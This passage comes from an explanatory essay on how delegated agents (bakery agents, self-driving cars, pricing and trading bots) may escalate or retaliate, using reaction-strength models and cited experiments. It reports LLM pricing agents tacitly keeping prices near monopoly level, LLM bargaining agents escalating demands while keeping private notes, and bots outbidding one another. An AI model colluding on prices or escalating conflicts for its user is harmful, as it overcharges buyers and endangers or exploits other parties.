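Adding up each row gives a quick check. The group settles if every agent's reaction strengths total less than 1, and diverges if every total is above 1. When some totals are above 1 and others below, the designer has to calculate the eigenvalue. The answer then depends on who reacts to whom, because hostility can sustain itself only through a loop of agents reacting to one another. An agent that overreacts to everyone does not make the group unstable if nobody reacts to it.

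Šiljak also proved that weakening any of the links cannot make a stable group unstable, and tends to lower the level at which everyone settles. Richardson had described an alliance as countries ceasing to react to one another's arms, so alliances should calm an arms race unless outsiders react more strongly to the allies than before. Similarly, reducing one agent's k is safe for the group as long as the others keep their own rules, but they might change them if they learn that this agent is easy to exploit.

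### Tit for tat when agents make mistakes

Tit for tat resembles an agent with r = 0 and k = 1. When two such agents interact, the product of their k values is 1, so a disturbance neither fades nor grows. If one misreads a move, the alternating defections that follow continue until one of them makes another mistake.

In *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007) calculated what happens in the long run when each player has a small chance of making the wrong move in every round. At any time, the two players are both cooperating, alternating, or both defecting. A single mistake by either player turns mutual cooperation or mutual defection into alternation. During alternation, a mistake by the player who was about to defect restores mutual cooperation, while a mistake by the player who was about to cooperate leads to mutual defection.

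Alternation is thus reachable by either player's mistake, but only one particular player's mistake leads from it back to mutual cooperation. Over time, the players spend half the rounds alternating, a quarter cooperating and a quarter defecting. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, alternation is worth 2.5 a round to each of them on average, so the overall average is

¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25

instead of the 3 that uninterrupted cooperation would have paid. Each player cooperates only half the time. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* makes the comparison that two players who chose at random would do as well.

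The error rate doesn't appear in this result. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, found that tit for tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise, though some unconditional generosity can repair it. What the error rate does affect is how long the deterioration takes. If e is the chance of a mistake on each move, the chance that a player cooperates in round t is

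½ + ½ × (1 − 2e)ᵗ

With one mistake in a hundred moves, this chance falls to ¾, halfway from 1 to ½, after about 34 rounds. With one in a thousand, it takes about 346 rounds. At that lower error rate, two bakers who swap slots once a week would take more than six years to reach ¾, and one of them would probably have raised the problem by then. Agents that exchange an offer every second would take less than six minutes.

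Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, found that noise also made human participants cooperate less when their partner played strict tit for tat. One of their examples of noise is an e-mail that goes unanswered because a local network has broken down, which is similar to a three-hour wait for a flour supplier.

### How people can escalate while trying to match

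An agent can return more than it receives without a rule requiring it to. In *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003), Shergill, Bays and colleagues had six pairs of people take turns pressing on each other's fingers through a device that measured force. A motor began each exchange with a light push of 0.25 newtons. The researchers told participants to reproduce the force they had just felt, and neither person in a pair knew the other's instructions. The force rose by an average of 38 per cent on each turn, which would correspond to a k of about 1.38, and after eight turns it had risen by 3.2 newtons.

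Shergill and colleagues traced this to perception. In a second experiment, 12 people matched a motor's push on their left finger by pressing on it with their right, and they consistently pressed too hard. They were much more accurate when they controlled the force with a joystick. This happens because the brain predicts the sensation caused by one's own movement and partly cancels it, so a push feels about half as strong when people produce it themselves. *Motor imagery involves predicting the sensory consequences of the imagined movement* reports that this difference between pressing directly and using a slider or joystick is a consistent finding.

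The pairs probably would not have kept escalating. Takagi, Bagnato and Burdet (2016), in *Facing the partner influences exchanges in force*, tested forces of up to 10 newtons and found that people returned too much force when the push was below about 2 newtons and too little when it was above. When 16 pairs exchanged forces from opposite sides of a curtain, they converged on 2 to 3 newtons, whether the first push was light or heavy. This pattern fits a positive r and a k below 1. Someone who answers a push of 0.25 with 0.35 returns 1.4 times what they felt, but a ratio at one low level cannot show whether k, the slope across levels, is above 1. A test of k therefore has to include severely hostile scripted counterparts.

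A software agent has no sense of touch to cause this error, and the joystick result suggests that acting through a device can remove it. But an agent that learns from Ruth's past replies may learn the error too. If she has always returned 1.2 units while believing she was returning 1, a faithful copy of her behaviour will return 1.2. The agent can also add its own error. If it perceives hostility as 20 per cent greater than it is, a user's k of 0.9 becomes 1.08 in practice, and two such agents will diverge instead of settling.

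### How concern for others turns into spite

So far, the value of k has been assumed rather than explained. Economists who study reciprocity have tried to explain what causes such reactions, and one of their models shows how a generous person can start to retaliate even though their character hasn't changed.

Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, assumes that people care about other people's money as well as their own. Each person has a coefficient a between −1 and 1, which is positive for altruists and negative for spiteful people. The value that person i places on a dollar going to person j, compared with a dollar of their own, is

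(aᵢ + λ × aⱼ) ÷ (1 + λ)

Person i usually doesn't know aⱼ and has to infer it from what j does. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much i's attitude depends on j's. If λ is zero, i treats kind and spiteful people alike.

Levine estimated these numbers mainly from the ultimatum game, in which one player demands a share of $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A λ of 0.45 fitted the results, with 28 per cent of players at 0.29, 52 per cent at −0.22 and 20 per cent at −0.9. The figure of 0.29 came from another game, in which some players gave money away in the last round. A λ of zero could not explain the data, because players spiteful enough to turn down $3 would then also have demanded more than most players did.

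Suppose Ruth is one of the altruists, with a coefficient of 0.29. If she thinks Tomas is one too, she values his dollar at 29 cents. If she decides he is spiteful, the value becomes (0.29 − 0.45 × 0.9) ÷ 1.45, or about minus 8 cents. She would now pay a dollar to make him lose about $13, though only her belief about him has changed. Someone from the middle group, with a coefficient of −0.22, is more hostile to a spiteful opponent and values their dollar at about minus 43 cents. If that opponent demands $7 and offers $3, accepting gains the player almost nothing overall (3 − 0.43 × 7 ≈ 0).

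These figures come from anonymous games over small sums, and Levine warns that the linear form would not suit large stakes. The model is still useful to a designer because it separates a person's preferences from her beliefs about other people. Ruth's agent must match both to represent her faithfully. If it had both of her coefficients but took a slow reply as proof of spite, it could retaliate when she would not.

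According to Levine, players in Matthew Rabin's 1993 model compare what they get with a fair amount and want to help or harm the other player accordingly. Levine's players care instead about whether the other person is nice. In Levine's model, one bad act can affect every later dealing by changing a player's view of the other's character, and an explanation can undo the damage only if it changes that view back. A designer could find out which model better fits a user by asking how they would treat a neighbour who once cheated them but has behaved well since.

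### What changes when agents do the reacting

People have always retaliated, and most quarrels over loading bays end without escalating very far. Delegation could make the same preferences more dangerous, partly because agents can respond to each other faster. Two agents with k = 1.1 and r = 1 pass a hostility level of 100 in the 26th round. At one exchange a day, that takes nearly a month, which gives Ruth plenty of time to notice and walk across the yard. At one exchange a second, it takes less than half a minute. Hammond and colleagues expect that delegation could in some circumstances increase the speed and scale of conflict, and note that split-second decisions can leave agents no chance to communicate.

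Agents can also deal with many more counterparts than their users could, which gives them more opportunities to misread someone and adds entries to every row of the reaction matrix. Ruth may hold a grudge against only one neighbour at a time because she is busy. Her agent could hold forty grudges at once, and a reaction that was harmless across a few encounters might then become harmful.

Building many users' agents on the same model could make escalation more or less common. Suppose half of all users have a k of 1.2, the other half have a k of 0.7, and they meet at random. A quarter of the pairs will have two users at 1.2, and only those pairs diverge. If everyone instead uses an agent built on one model that reacts at 0.95 whatever its user wants, no pair diverges, but if that model reacts at 1.2, every pair does. Variety among people puts some limit on how many pairs escalate at once.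 Agents may have less of that variety because, as Hammond and colleagues point out, developers now derive many systems from the same base model.

Models seem to differ in how readily they escalate. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) had language models play a game about sovereignty over Greenland. In the English-language runs, escalation rates ranged from 8.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 31.7 per cent for Kimi K2.6. These rates combine the baseline with the reaction strength, so they cannot replace a measurement of k. The software around the model also matters. In *ClashBench*, GLM-5.3 decided differently about whether to interfere in 18.8 per cent of identical cases when run under two harnesses (the programs that connect a model to its tools), although the overall rates were similar. A designer who changes the model or the harness should measure r and k again.

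Finally, agents may lack the cues that help people hold back. Takagi and colleagues also had 15 pairs exchange forces face to face. Of the 30 participants, 22 returned much less force than people behind the curtain did, and their exchanges faded quickly. In each pair, either both partners held back or neither did. Takagi and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was the other person's gaze, discomfort at sitting so close, or visible signs of how hard the push had been. All of these are missing when two agents exchange text. Tomas's agent could have sent a message saying it was waiting for a supplier, which might have had the same effect with little effort, but somebody would have had to design it to do so.

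### Where the model stops working

Hostility cannot grow without limit, because agents run out of budget, slots to cancel and people to complain to. On a scale from 0 to 10, two agents with k = 1.1 and r = 1 reach the maximum in the eighth round and stay there. A forecast of divergence therefore means that both agents will end up doing the worst they can, which depends on the powers their users have given them. Faria and Martynyuk cap grievances in their equations, reasoning that even hatred reaches a saturation point. The cap does not prevent runaway escalation if the countries react too strongly to each other's arms, so a designer needs to limit the actions themselves.

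Reaction strength may also vary with the situation. *Both partners' negative emotion drives aggression during couples' conflict* had couples choose how loud a blast of noise to give each other. The researchers expected the blasts to get louder over time but found no evidence of this. The partners did retaliate, with a correlation of 0.44 between one blast and the next. If the blasts varied about equally on both sides, this corresponds to a slope of 0.44, and two people who react that strongly would settle quickly. So some retaliation among users is no reason to assume that their k is above 1.

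Agents may also be able to leave. If Ruth's agent stops dealing with Tomas's, the links between them drop to zero, and by Šiljak's result this cannot make the rest of the group less stable. But leaving may still weaken cooperation. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) warns that agents that constantly search for and switch between options could destabilise markets that would otherwise have reached a cooperative equilibrium. This is probably because an agent that can quickly find a new partner loses less when the old one retaliates.

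The largest error arises when a threat makes the other side back down, because k is then negative. Suppose Ruth's agent still has a k of 1.2, but Tomas's has −0.7, so it becomes milder as hers becomes more hostile. They settle at about 1.2 and 0.2 instead of 13.75 and 10.6. People who favour deterrence are counting on this response. When k can be negative, hostility settles only if the product of the two k values is between −1 and 1. If the product is below −1, the two sides overcorrect, and their hostility swings more widely each time until it hits a limit.

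A person may respond to a rising threat first by yielding and then by retaliating, and no single value of k can describe both reactions. *Men's impulsivity underpins gender differences in aggressive behaviour* reports such a cycle in another experiment in which opponents chose blast levels for each other. When one side escalated, the other often tried at first to calm things down. If the escalation continued, the second side matched it, and the first then backed down. Averaged over all the pairs, the swings were small, about 0.16 of a level around a mean of 3.4. If an agent's user reacts this way, the designer has to estimate separate reactions for the opening of a dispute and for its later stages, then simulate the exchange round by round.

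## Judging the risk among driving agents

The calculation uses two numbers for each agent, a baseline r and a reaction strength k. The settings carmakers offer customers mostly change the baseline. A car is more likely to pick up retaliation by learning from how humans drive than from these settings.

### Driving profiles

Adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and slows down for the car ahead, usually lets the driver set the following distance. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) also steers and changes lanes, though the driver has to supervise it. Users choose among five driving profiles, from Sloth to Mad Max. Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode* reports that Tesla added Mad Max in October 2025, promising "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the Hurry profile. Tesla had tried a mode of that name in 2018 and dropped it after public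 outcry, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation*.

The profiles replaced a setting that let drivers cap the car's speed. In August 2026, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, indicated that the company had no plans to bring the cap back, according to IT之家's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026). Tesla wants to train the system to match its occupants' preferences instead. For now, one choice sets both speed and style, so drivers can't choose brisk lane changes at a modest speed. The profiles also change between software updates. Some owners complained that Standard drove too fast, while others found Mad Max driving below the speed limit. A tester therefore can't rely on a profile's name and has to measure the car's behaviour again after each update.

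The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, asked Tesla for information about Mad Max soon after its release because some drivers had reported that it could exceed speed limits. NHTSA added that the human behind the wheel "is fully responsible" for driving the car and obeying traffic laws (Claims Journal, 2025). Earlier that month, the agency had opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas with FSD after dozens of reports of traffic violations and crashes. The OECD's *Tesla's FSD 'Mad Max' Mode Promotes Aggressive, Law-Breaking AI Driving* (2025) classed the mode as a hazard, meaning it could plausibly lead to harm, rather than as an incident.

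In 2022, Tesla had to recall an assertive driving feature that let cars roll through stop signs. Regulators said the feature violated traffic laws, according to Insurance Business' *Tesla under scrutiny as it slips out 'Mad Max' driving mode*.

Mad Max was still available in August 2026. By October, NHTSA was reviewing a petition that accuses a different Tesla product, its robotaxis, of speeding in active school zones. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the agency estimated about 1,000 vehicles were affected. A robotaxi's passenger isn't driving, so the regulator cannot give the same answer about who is responsible.

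These disputes are all about speed and obedience to traffic law. Tesla's description of Mad Max does not cover what the car does after somebody cuts in front of it. A car with this profile could have a high r and a k of zero, overtaking briskly but never retaliating. It might still start a conflict, because a human driver may take a close pass as an insult. Tesla's plan to match the car to its occupants would raise a more serious problem if the car also matched how they respond to provocation.

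### How human drivers react to one another

Many drivers retaliate. Steinbach, Kasha and colleagues (2025), in *Aggressive Driving and Road Rage*, held focus groups with 53 Americans who admitted to driving aggressively, then surveyed a representative sample of 3,020 drivers for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. In the previous year, 42 per cent had tapped their brakes on purpose because someone was following too closely, and 45 per cent had deliberately slowed down when another driver clearly wanted them to speed up. More dangerous acts were much rarer. Eight per cent had followed someone intending to confront them, and 3 per cent had bumped another vehicle on purpose.

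The survey also asked people who drove aggressively at least occasionally why they did so. Of these, 42 per cent said it was at least sometimes because of something that had happened on the road, but 65 per cent said it was at least sometimes to avoid danger. One man in the focus groups said he would accelerate to 90 miles an hour to get away from a truck beside him. This reaction is defensive in the same sense as Tomas's block booking, but the truck driver might easily see it as aggression.

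Aggression was also more common among drivers who had been exposed to more of it. Steinbach and colleagues divided drivers into four groups by how much aggressive driving they had witnessed or experienced. In the least exposed group, 9 per cent engaged in three or more aggressive behaviours fairly often or regularly. The share rose to 21, 27 and 43 per cent in the groups with progressively more exposure. After adjustment for age, income and other factors, the rate in the most exposed group was still almost four times that in the least exposed group.

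The American motoring organisation AAA announced these results as *Aggression Behind the Wheel is Contagious* (2025) and described a self-perpetuating cycle, which may be right, but the survey cannot establish it. Each driver reported both their own aggression and other people's, and someone who cuts others off will be honked at more. Congestion could also make everyone in an area drive worse. Even if aggression spreads, some of the spread may be conformity. A man in the focus groups said he drove the way his neighbourhood drove and was more relaxed in beach towns. A car trained on drivers like him would learn a higher baseline level of aggression in some places without becoming more inclined to retaliate.

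People also hold back for reasons that may not apply to a driving agent. When drivers were asked why they resisted the temptation to drive aggressively, 78 per cent mentioned the risk of an accident and 37 per cent the fear that the other driver would retaliate. Parents in the focus groups overwhelmingly said they were calmer with their children in the car. A system that learns only from the view of the road could not detect a child in the back seat. It would learn an average of how the parent drives with and without children, and would react more strongly than the parent does when the children are in the car.

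### Bargaining over road space

*Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026) looked for escalation between two language-model agents. One bargained for all the autonomous vehicles on a road and the other for all the human-driven ones. Both ran on Gemma3-12B, a small Google model. In each round, each agent demanded a share of the road, from 0 to 1, and sent a message to justify it. It also recorded a target and a note that the other agent could not see. If the two demands added up to 1 or less, each side got the share it had demanded. Each extra round reduced the value of a deal by a tenth. After five rounds without a deal, the road was split in proportion to the number of vehicles on each side.

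Zhou and colleagues tested 45 mixtures of traffic, with and without background facts about traffic flow and safety. They told each agent either to be fair to both sides or to get as much road as possible. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 1,080 trials, and 750 of these ended in agreement.

| Instructions | Agreements | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both aggressive | 83 of 270 | 30.7% |
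| Autonomous side aggressive, human side fair | 169 of 270 | 62.6% |
| Autonomous side fair, human side aggressive | 229 of 270 | 84.8% |
| Both fair | 269 of 270 | 99.6% |

The two middle rows suggest that fairness helped more on the autonomous side, but the two aggressive agents had different instructions. The one for autonomous vehicles was told to pursue road share "even if this harms" the other side, while the human-side one was told only that the other side might get less road. The harsher wording could explain some of the gap. The background facts mattered mainly when the autonomous side was aggressive and the human side fair. In that case, agreement was 54.8 per cent with the facts and 70.4 per cent without them, perhaps because each side could use them to argue for more road.

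Zhou and colleagues counted a trial as containing conflict escalation if one agent criticised or pressed the other and the other responded by raising its demand. This happened in all 330 breakdowns but in only 20 of the 750 agreements, or 2.7 per cent. Much of this contrast follows from the rules. Agents reach a deal only if their demands add up to 1 or less, so raising a demand directly moves them away from it. The contrast is therefore weaker evidence that escalation ruins negotiations than it first appears.

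The agents also had very little opportunity to escalate in trials that ended in agreement. No agent can raise its demand in the first round, because it has no earlier demand to raise. Of the experiment's 4,958 turns, the breakdowns account for 3,300, at ten turns each, which leaves 1,658 turns, or 829 rounds, for the 750 agreements. At most 79 agreements can therefore have lasted beyond the first round. Escalation occurred in 20 agreements, which is at least a quarter of those that lasted that long. The figure of 2.7 per cent greatly understates how common escalation was in agreements that left room for it. Even so, of the 350 trials with escalation, only those 20, or about 6 per cent, ended in agreement. Zhou and colleagues caution that breakdowns offered more opportunities to escalate and that the association is not causal.

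One of the printed breakdowns shows how a concession can fail. Both agents had aggressive instructions. Over five rounds, the agent for autonomous vehicles lowered its demand from 0.85 to 0.65, while the human-side agent raised its own from 0.30 to 0.50. In its private notes, the human-side agent called the other's concessions superficial and a stalling tactic. It moved last and could have reached a deal by asking for 0.35, but it asked for 0.50, and the fallback rule gave its side 0.22. The study's measure counts this trial as escalation, although the combined demand stayed at 1.15 throughout. In another breakdown, the combined demand rose from 1.05 to 1.42.

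Whether the agents raised their demands distinguished agreements from breakdowns better than their tone did. After one agent pressed the other to give way, the other pressed back about equally often in agreements (43 per cent) and breakdowns (42 per cent). But it raised its demand in 42 per cent of such cases in agreements and 67 per cent in breakdowns. Someone monitoring a group of agents should therefore pay more attention to what the agents claim or take than to how rudely they talk.

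The experiment does not measure whether agents carry out a user's wish to retaliate. Zhou and colleagues instructed agents to be aggressive or fair, which sets the baseline, but did not tell them how to respond to provocation. The experiment also involved no driving. The two agents represented whole populations of vehicles, and the researchers did not assume that real cars would argue over the road in words.

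### Amplification without hostility

The best measurements of how cars react to one another come from adaptive cruise control. If each car slows by more than the car in front of it did, a slight touch on the brakes can bring traffic to a crawl further back. Engineers call a line of cars *string stable* if disturbances shrink as they pass along it and *string unstable* if they grow.

In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. They fitted a mathematical model to each car's behaviour at its shortest and longest following distances and found all seven cars unstable at both. They then put seven identical cars behind a lead car that slowed from 50 miles an hour to 44. Each car braked harder than the one ahead of it. The seventh slowed by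 about 25 miles an hour and fell below the minimum speed for its cruise control, which handed control back to the driver.

Growth from 6 to 25 over seven cars means that each car multiplied the slowdown by about 1.23 on average. This is similar to a k of 1.23, but the stability rule for a group would miss the problem. Each car reacts only to the car ahead, so no loop sustains the disturbance and the largest eigenvalue can be below 1. Every car eventually returns to its normal speed, but the disturbance grows from car to car rather than from round to round. For agents arranged in a line, a designer therefore also needs to multiply the reaction strengths along the line to see how large a small disturbance will be at the end.

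A simple model shows why the following distance matters. Suppose a car adjusts its speed v according to

dv/dt = (1/τ) × ((s − ℓ)/T − v)

where s is the distance from its front bumper to the front bumper of the car ahead, ℓ is the length of a car, T is the time gap it tries to keep and τ is how long it takes to adjust. A single car behind a steady leader always settles. But a long line is string stable only if T is at least 2τ, as Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, explain. A car that takes one second to adjust would have to stay two seconds behind the next. Human drivers typically keep a gap of one to two seconds. Systems that also respond to the leader's speed can manage with a smaller gap.

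In most of Gunter and colleagues' simulations, disturbances grew more slowly at the longest following distance, although for one model the setting made almost no difference. A driver who chooses a short gap may therefore make the traffic behind worse without noticing. Korbmacher and colleagues conclude from later experiments that commercial systems are still not string stable, meaning that disturbances can grow as they pass from car to car. They attribute this to manufacturers' preference for comfort and smooth driving, which suits each car's passengers but makes the car slow to respond, worsening disturbances for the people behind.

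The results show that companies have sold automatic systems that amplify the braking ahead of them, and that a problem can be hard to see in one car but obvious in a line of eight. They don't show that cars with vindictive users would feud, because no car in the line retaliates or treats the braking ahead as an attack.

Human drivers also amplify disturbances in traffic. In a 2008 experiment that Korbmacher and colleagues describe, 22 people driving around a circular track produced a traffic jam without any obstacle. Gunter and colleagues note that cruise control might still amplify disturbances less than people do. In another experiment, with 21 vehicles on a circular track, the stop-and-go waves largely disappeared when a single car switched to a controller with a long time gap. One mild agent can therefore stabilize a group even if the others drive as before.

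### Safety limits and the exploitation of cautious cars

Physical danger limits what one car can do to another. A car can block someone from merging, or speed up to stop them from overtaking, but more aggressive moves, such as braking sharply in front of a tailgater, put its own passengers at risk. A man in the AAA focus groups who had braked like this called it petty and extremely dangerous. An agent that puts avoiding collisions above everything else will have to give way before a dispute gets that far, whatever its user would have done. This protection depends on the software, and the reports behind NHTSA's investigation suggest that the software can fail. A collision can also happen at the first or second step of a dispute, before hostility has built up.

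When another driver cuts in, the safe response is usually to slow down and make room. The car's k is then negative, because the car yields more as the other driver becomes more aggressive. The two will not escalate, but the other driver learns that pushing in works.

Suppose that waiting at a merge delays a driver by five seconds. Pushing in avoids the delay if the other car yields, but if it doesn't, the fright and the risk are as bad as losing 100 seconds. Pushing in is then better than waiting only if the other car yields more than 95 per cent of the time. People who yield nine times out of ten are unpredictable enough to make this driver wait, but the driver will push in front of a car that always yields. The car's manufacturer could restore the deterrent by programming it to refuse to yield one time in ten, but each refusal would expose the passengers to a possible crash.

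There is little direct evidence of how often drivers exploit cautious cars. Korbmacher and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which seven cars with cruise control and lane centring travelled almost 500 kilometres on public roads. The cars had trouble staying together because human drivers kept changing lanes aggressively around them. Those drivers may have taken any gap they saw, without knowing or caring that the cars were automated. Cautious driving can also attract hostility. In Steinbach and colleagues' survey, 39 per cent of drivers said they had tailgated another vehicle in the past year to make it speed up or move over. Many passengers prefer a defensive car, but they may like it less once other drivers start cutting in front of it or tailgating it.

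A longer following distance helps absorb slowdowns, but it also leaves more room for someone to cut in. The car then has to brake to restore its gap, which starts a new slowdown for everyone behind. Retaliation would not fix this. Closing the gap a little where it is safe might make cutting in less tempting, but it might also make the line of cars somewhat less stable.

On this evidence, mutual retaliation between two self-driving cars is a smaller risk than amplified braking or the exploitation of cautious cars. Retaliation is more plausible where one of the drivers is human, or where a car has learned its user's responses and the stakes seem low, as in a slow merge or a car park. A tester could test for this in those settings by having another vehicle cut in at several levels of aggressiveness and then signal to merge. If the car makes room for an unfamiliar vehicle but not for the one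 that just cut in, it is retaliating.

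## Judging the risk among trading and pricing agents

A driving agent that retaliates may crash, but a pricing agent only changes a price, which it can change again a second later. Sellers also have ordinary commercial reasons to respond to a rival's move, so many users will want an agent that does. Depending on how the agents respond to one another, prices may keep rising, fall in a price war, or stay high because every seller expects rivals to retaliate against a price cut.

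Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high using only public information, such as one another's prices. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that sellers in explicit collusion communicate, for example through a side channel.

### A textbook for $23.7 million

In April 2011, two sellers on Amazon were offering new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology textbook, for more than a million dollars each. The biologist Michael Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, worked out why by watching the prices. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each full round therefore multiplied the price by

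0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

which is an increase of almost 27 per cent.

Eisen's figures fit this rule closely. Starting from the $3,536,675.57 he saw early on, eight more rounds bring the price within $50 of the peak, $23,698,655.93. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) gives the same peak and dates it to 18 April, when profnath noticed. The next day, profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.27 times as much. Under the same two rules, prices would then have taken 51 rounds, or about seven weeks, to return to the peak.

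Each rule made some sense on its own. Profnath presumably wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. Eisen suspects that bordeebook did not own a copy and would have had to buy one elsewhere to fill an order, so it needed a margin. Prices kept rising because the product of the two factors was above 1, the same condition that makes hostility grow between two agents, although neither seller was punishing the other. With profnath at 0.9983, any markup above 0.17 per cent would have been enough. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the rise, but Eisen remarks that neither had a built-in sanity check.

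The same arithmetic produces a price war when the factors are below 1. Suppose Ruth's and Tomas's agents also set the price of croissants, which cost $1.50 to make and sell for $3, and each agent always sets its price 2 per cent below the other's. At one cut a minute, the price falls below cost on the 35th cut, after just over half an hour. Customers would benefit from the lower prices, and the owners could protect themselves by giving their agents a minimum price.

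### Bidding for priority on Ethereum

Automated traders on Ethereum have outbid one another much faster than the booksellers did. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public record of transactions that a network of computers extends one block at a time. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) studied a period when the computers that assembled the blocks, called miners, had an incentive to put the transactions with the highest fees first. The order mattered to bots that looked for mispriced offers on exchanges running on the blockchain, because only the first bot to reach an offer could take it. That bot could buy a token and resell it at a higher price within a single transaction, so its revenue was certain.

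In November 2018, an apparent typo in a price left about 0.79 ether (Ethereum's currency), or $267, for the first bot to claim it. Two bots opened with bids of about 25 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit of computation. They made 85 bids between them in under 14 seconds, and the last was 8,856 gwei. One bot's published bids fit a rule of adding exactly 15 per cent each time. The miner used a 134-gwei bid made about five seconds in, so the winner paid only about $5.

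The last bids exceeded the prize. The bot that offered 8,856 gwei would have paid 1.0 ether for revenue of 0.79 if its transaction had needed as much computation as the winner's. But a losing bot also pays, because its failed transaction still uses computation, in this case about 30 per cent as much. If that bot had stopped at its previous bid of 7,701 gwei and lost, it would have paid 0.26 ether. Raising the bid and winning would have lost it only 0.21. A bot can therefore have a good reason for every raise without a retaliatory motive, even after both bots have passed the point where either could make money.

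Daian and colleagues also show how a threat of retaliation could hold the bidding down. The two bots take turns, each raising its own bid by the smallest step the network's software allows, usually 12.5 per cent. If one bids too early or too much, the other immediately bids so high that nobody can profit. This is the grim rule from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, applied within a single auction. Daian and colleagues prove that, under conditions like Ethereum's at the time, two bots can follow such a plan with neither able to gain by breaking it. The threat works only if a bot learns that the other has broken the plan soon enough to respond before the block is finished, so the speed that makes escalation harder for people to stop also makes breaking the plan less attractive.

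It is less clear that real bots restrained themselves in this way. Over time, the typical raise converged on 12.5 and 15 per cent. Daian and colleagues interpret this as movement towards cooperation, though they do not claim that the bots followed that exact plan. But a bot trying only to outbid its rival as cheaply as possible would also use the smallest raise. Auctions also came to have more raises, at shorter intervals, which does not look like growing restraint. Any money the bots saved came at the miners' expense.

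Having each bot submit a single sealed bid can remove the reactions, because no bot can respond to another's bid. Daian and colleagues expected sealed bids to become the norm on proof-of-stake blockchains, where the right to add a block depends on deposited currency. Ethereum switched to proof of stake in 2022. Sealed bids may not leave the bots better off, however. In the paper's model of a sealed-bid auction, each bot bids almost the full value of the prize, and nearly all the profit goes to whoever assembles the block.

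### Fast feedback in the 2010 flash crash

Programs can also cause a collapse without responding to any particular opponent. On 6 May 2010, US share indices that had already fallen that day lost another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. In a joint report, the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission put much of the blame for this flash crash on one investor's program for selling 75,000 stock-index futures contracts. The program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another, which raised the volume and so made the program sell faster. Others have disputed how much the program mattered.

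The selling program would have acted the same way whoever was on the other side, so it was not retaliating, and making it less prone to retaliate would have changed nothing. An instruction to stop selling when the price dropped sharply might have helped. A tester can check whether a trading agent retaliates by repeating the same price movement and changing only who appears to have caused it.

### How retaliation can keep prices high

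Retaliation can also make prices too stable. In an experiment that Calvano and colleagues published in 2020, pricing programs competed repeatedly without being told to cooperate. The programs used Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how much long-run profit each choice brings. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that these programs kept prices above the competitive level with strategies that resembled rewards and punishments. If one seller cut its price, the other did too, then raised it again over several rounds. The prospect of punishment can deter the first cut, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

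High prices are not proof of retaliation, however. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) reports evidence of collusion among German petrol stations after pricing algorithms arrived there in 2017, but it also describes research that attributes collusion to too little exploration. In one simulated financial market, random noise made aggressive trading look like a mistake. The programs then all traded cautiously and explored too little to discover the error.

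In a similar example, *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested several learning programs in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most pairings ended up charging close to cost, including 20 of the 21 that did not involve a method called UCB. When two UCB programs met, the price stayed at 0.93 on a scale from cost (0) to the highest allowed price (1). UCB learns only from its own profits and ignores the rival's price, so neither program was identifying and punishing price cuts. A designer looking for retaliation to remove would find none, and buyers would still be overcharged.

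### Language models as sellers

Q-learning programs need a long training period, but language models can reach high prices soon after they start. Fish and colleagues had two agents built on GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote plans for itself to read in the next round. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning retaliation or price wars. Each unit cost $1 to produce. At that cost, sellers competing in a single round would charge about $1.47, and a monopolist controlling both sellers would charge $1.92.

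Small differences in the wording of the instructions had a large effect. One version repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the sellers' profits came close to the monopoly level. Another mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, and prices averaged $1.69. Fish and colleagues reran the first version with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, and prices averaged $1.79.

Fear of a price war seems to be part of the explanation. Fish and colleagues reran particular rounds after replacing an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agents charged about 4 cents more on average. A sentence about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. These effects are only about 5 per cent of the gap between cost and the monopoly price, and the procedure also erased the agents' other notes. Much of the behaviour therefore remains unexplained.

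The agents also reacted to each other's actual prices. Under the first instructions, an agent's next price was about 10 cents lower for each dollar by which its rival's price was lower, and it carried over 48 per cent of any change in its own price. A lasting cut by the rival would therefore lower the agent's price by

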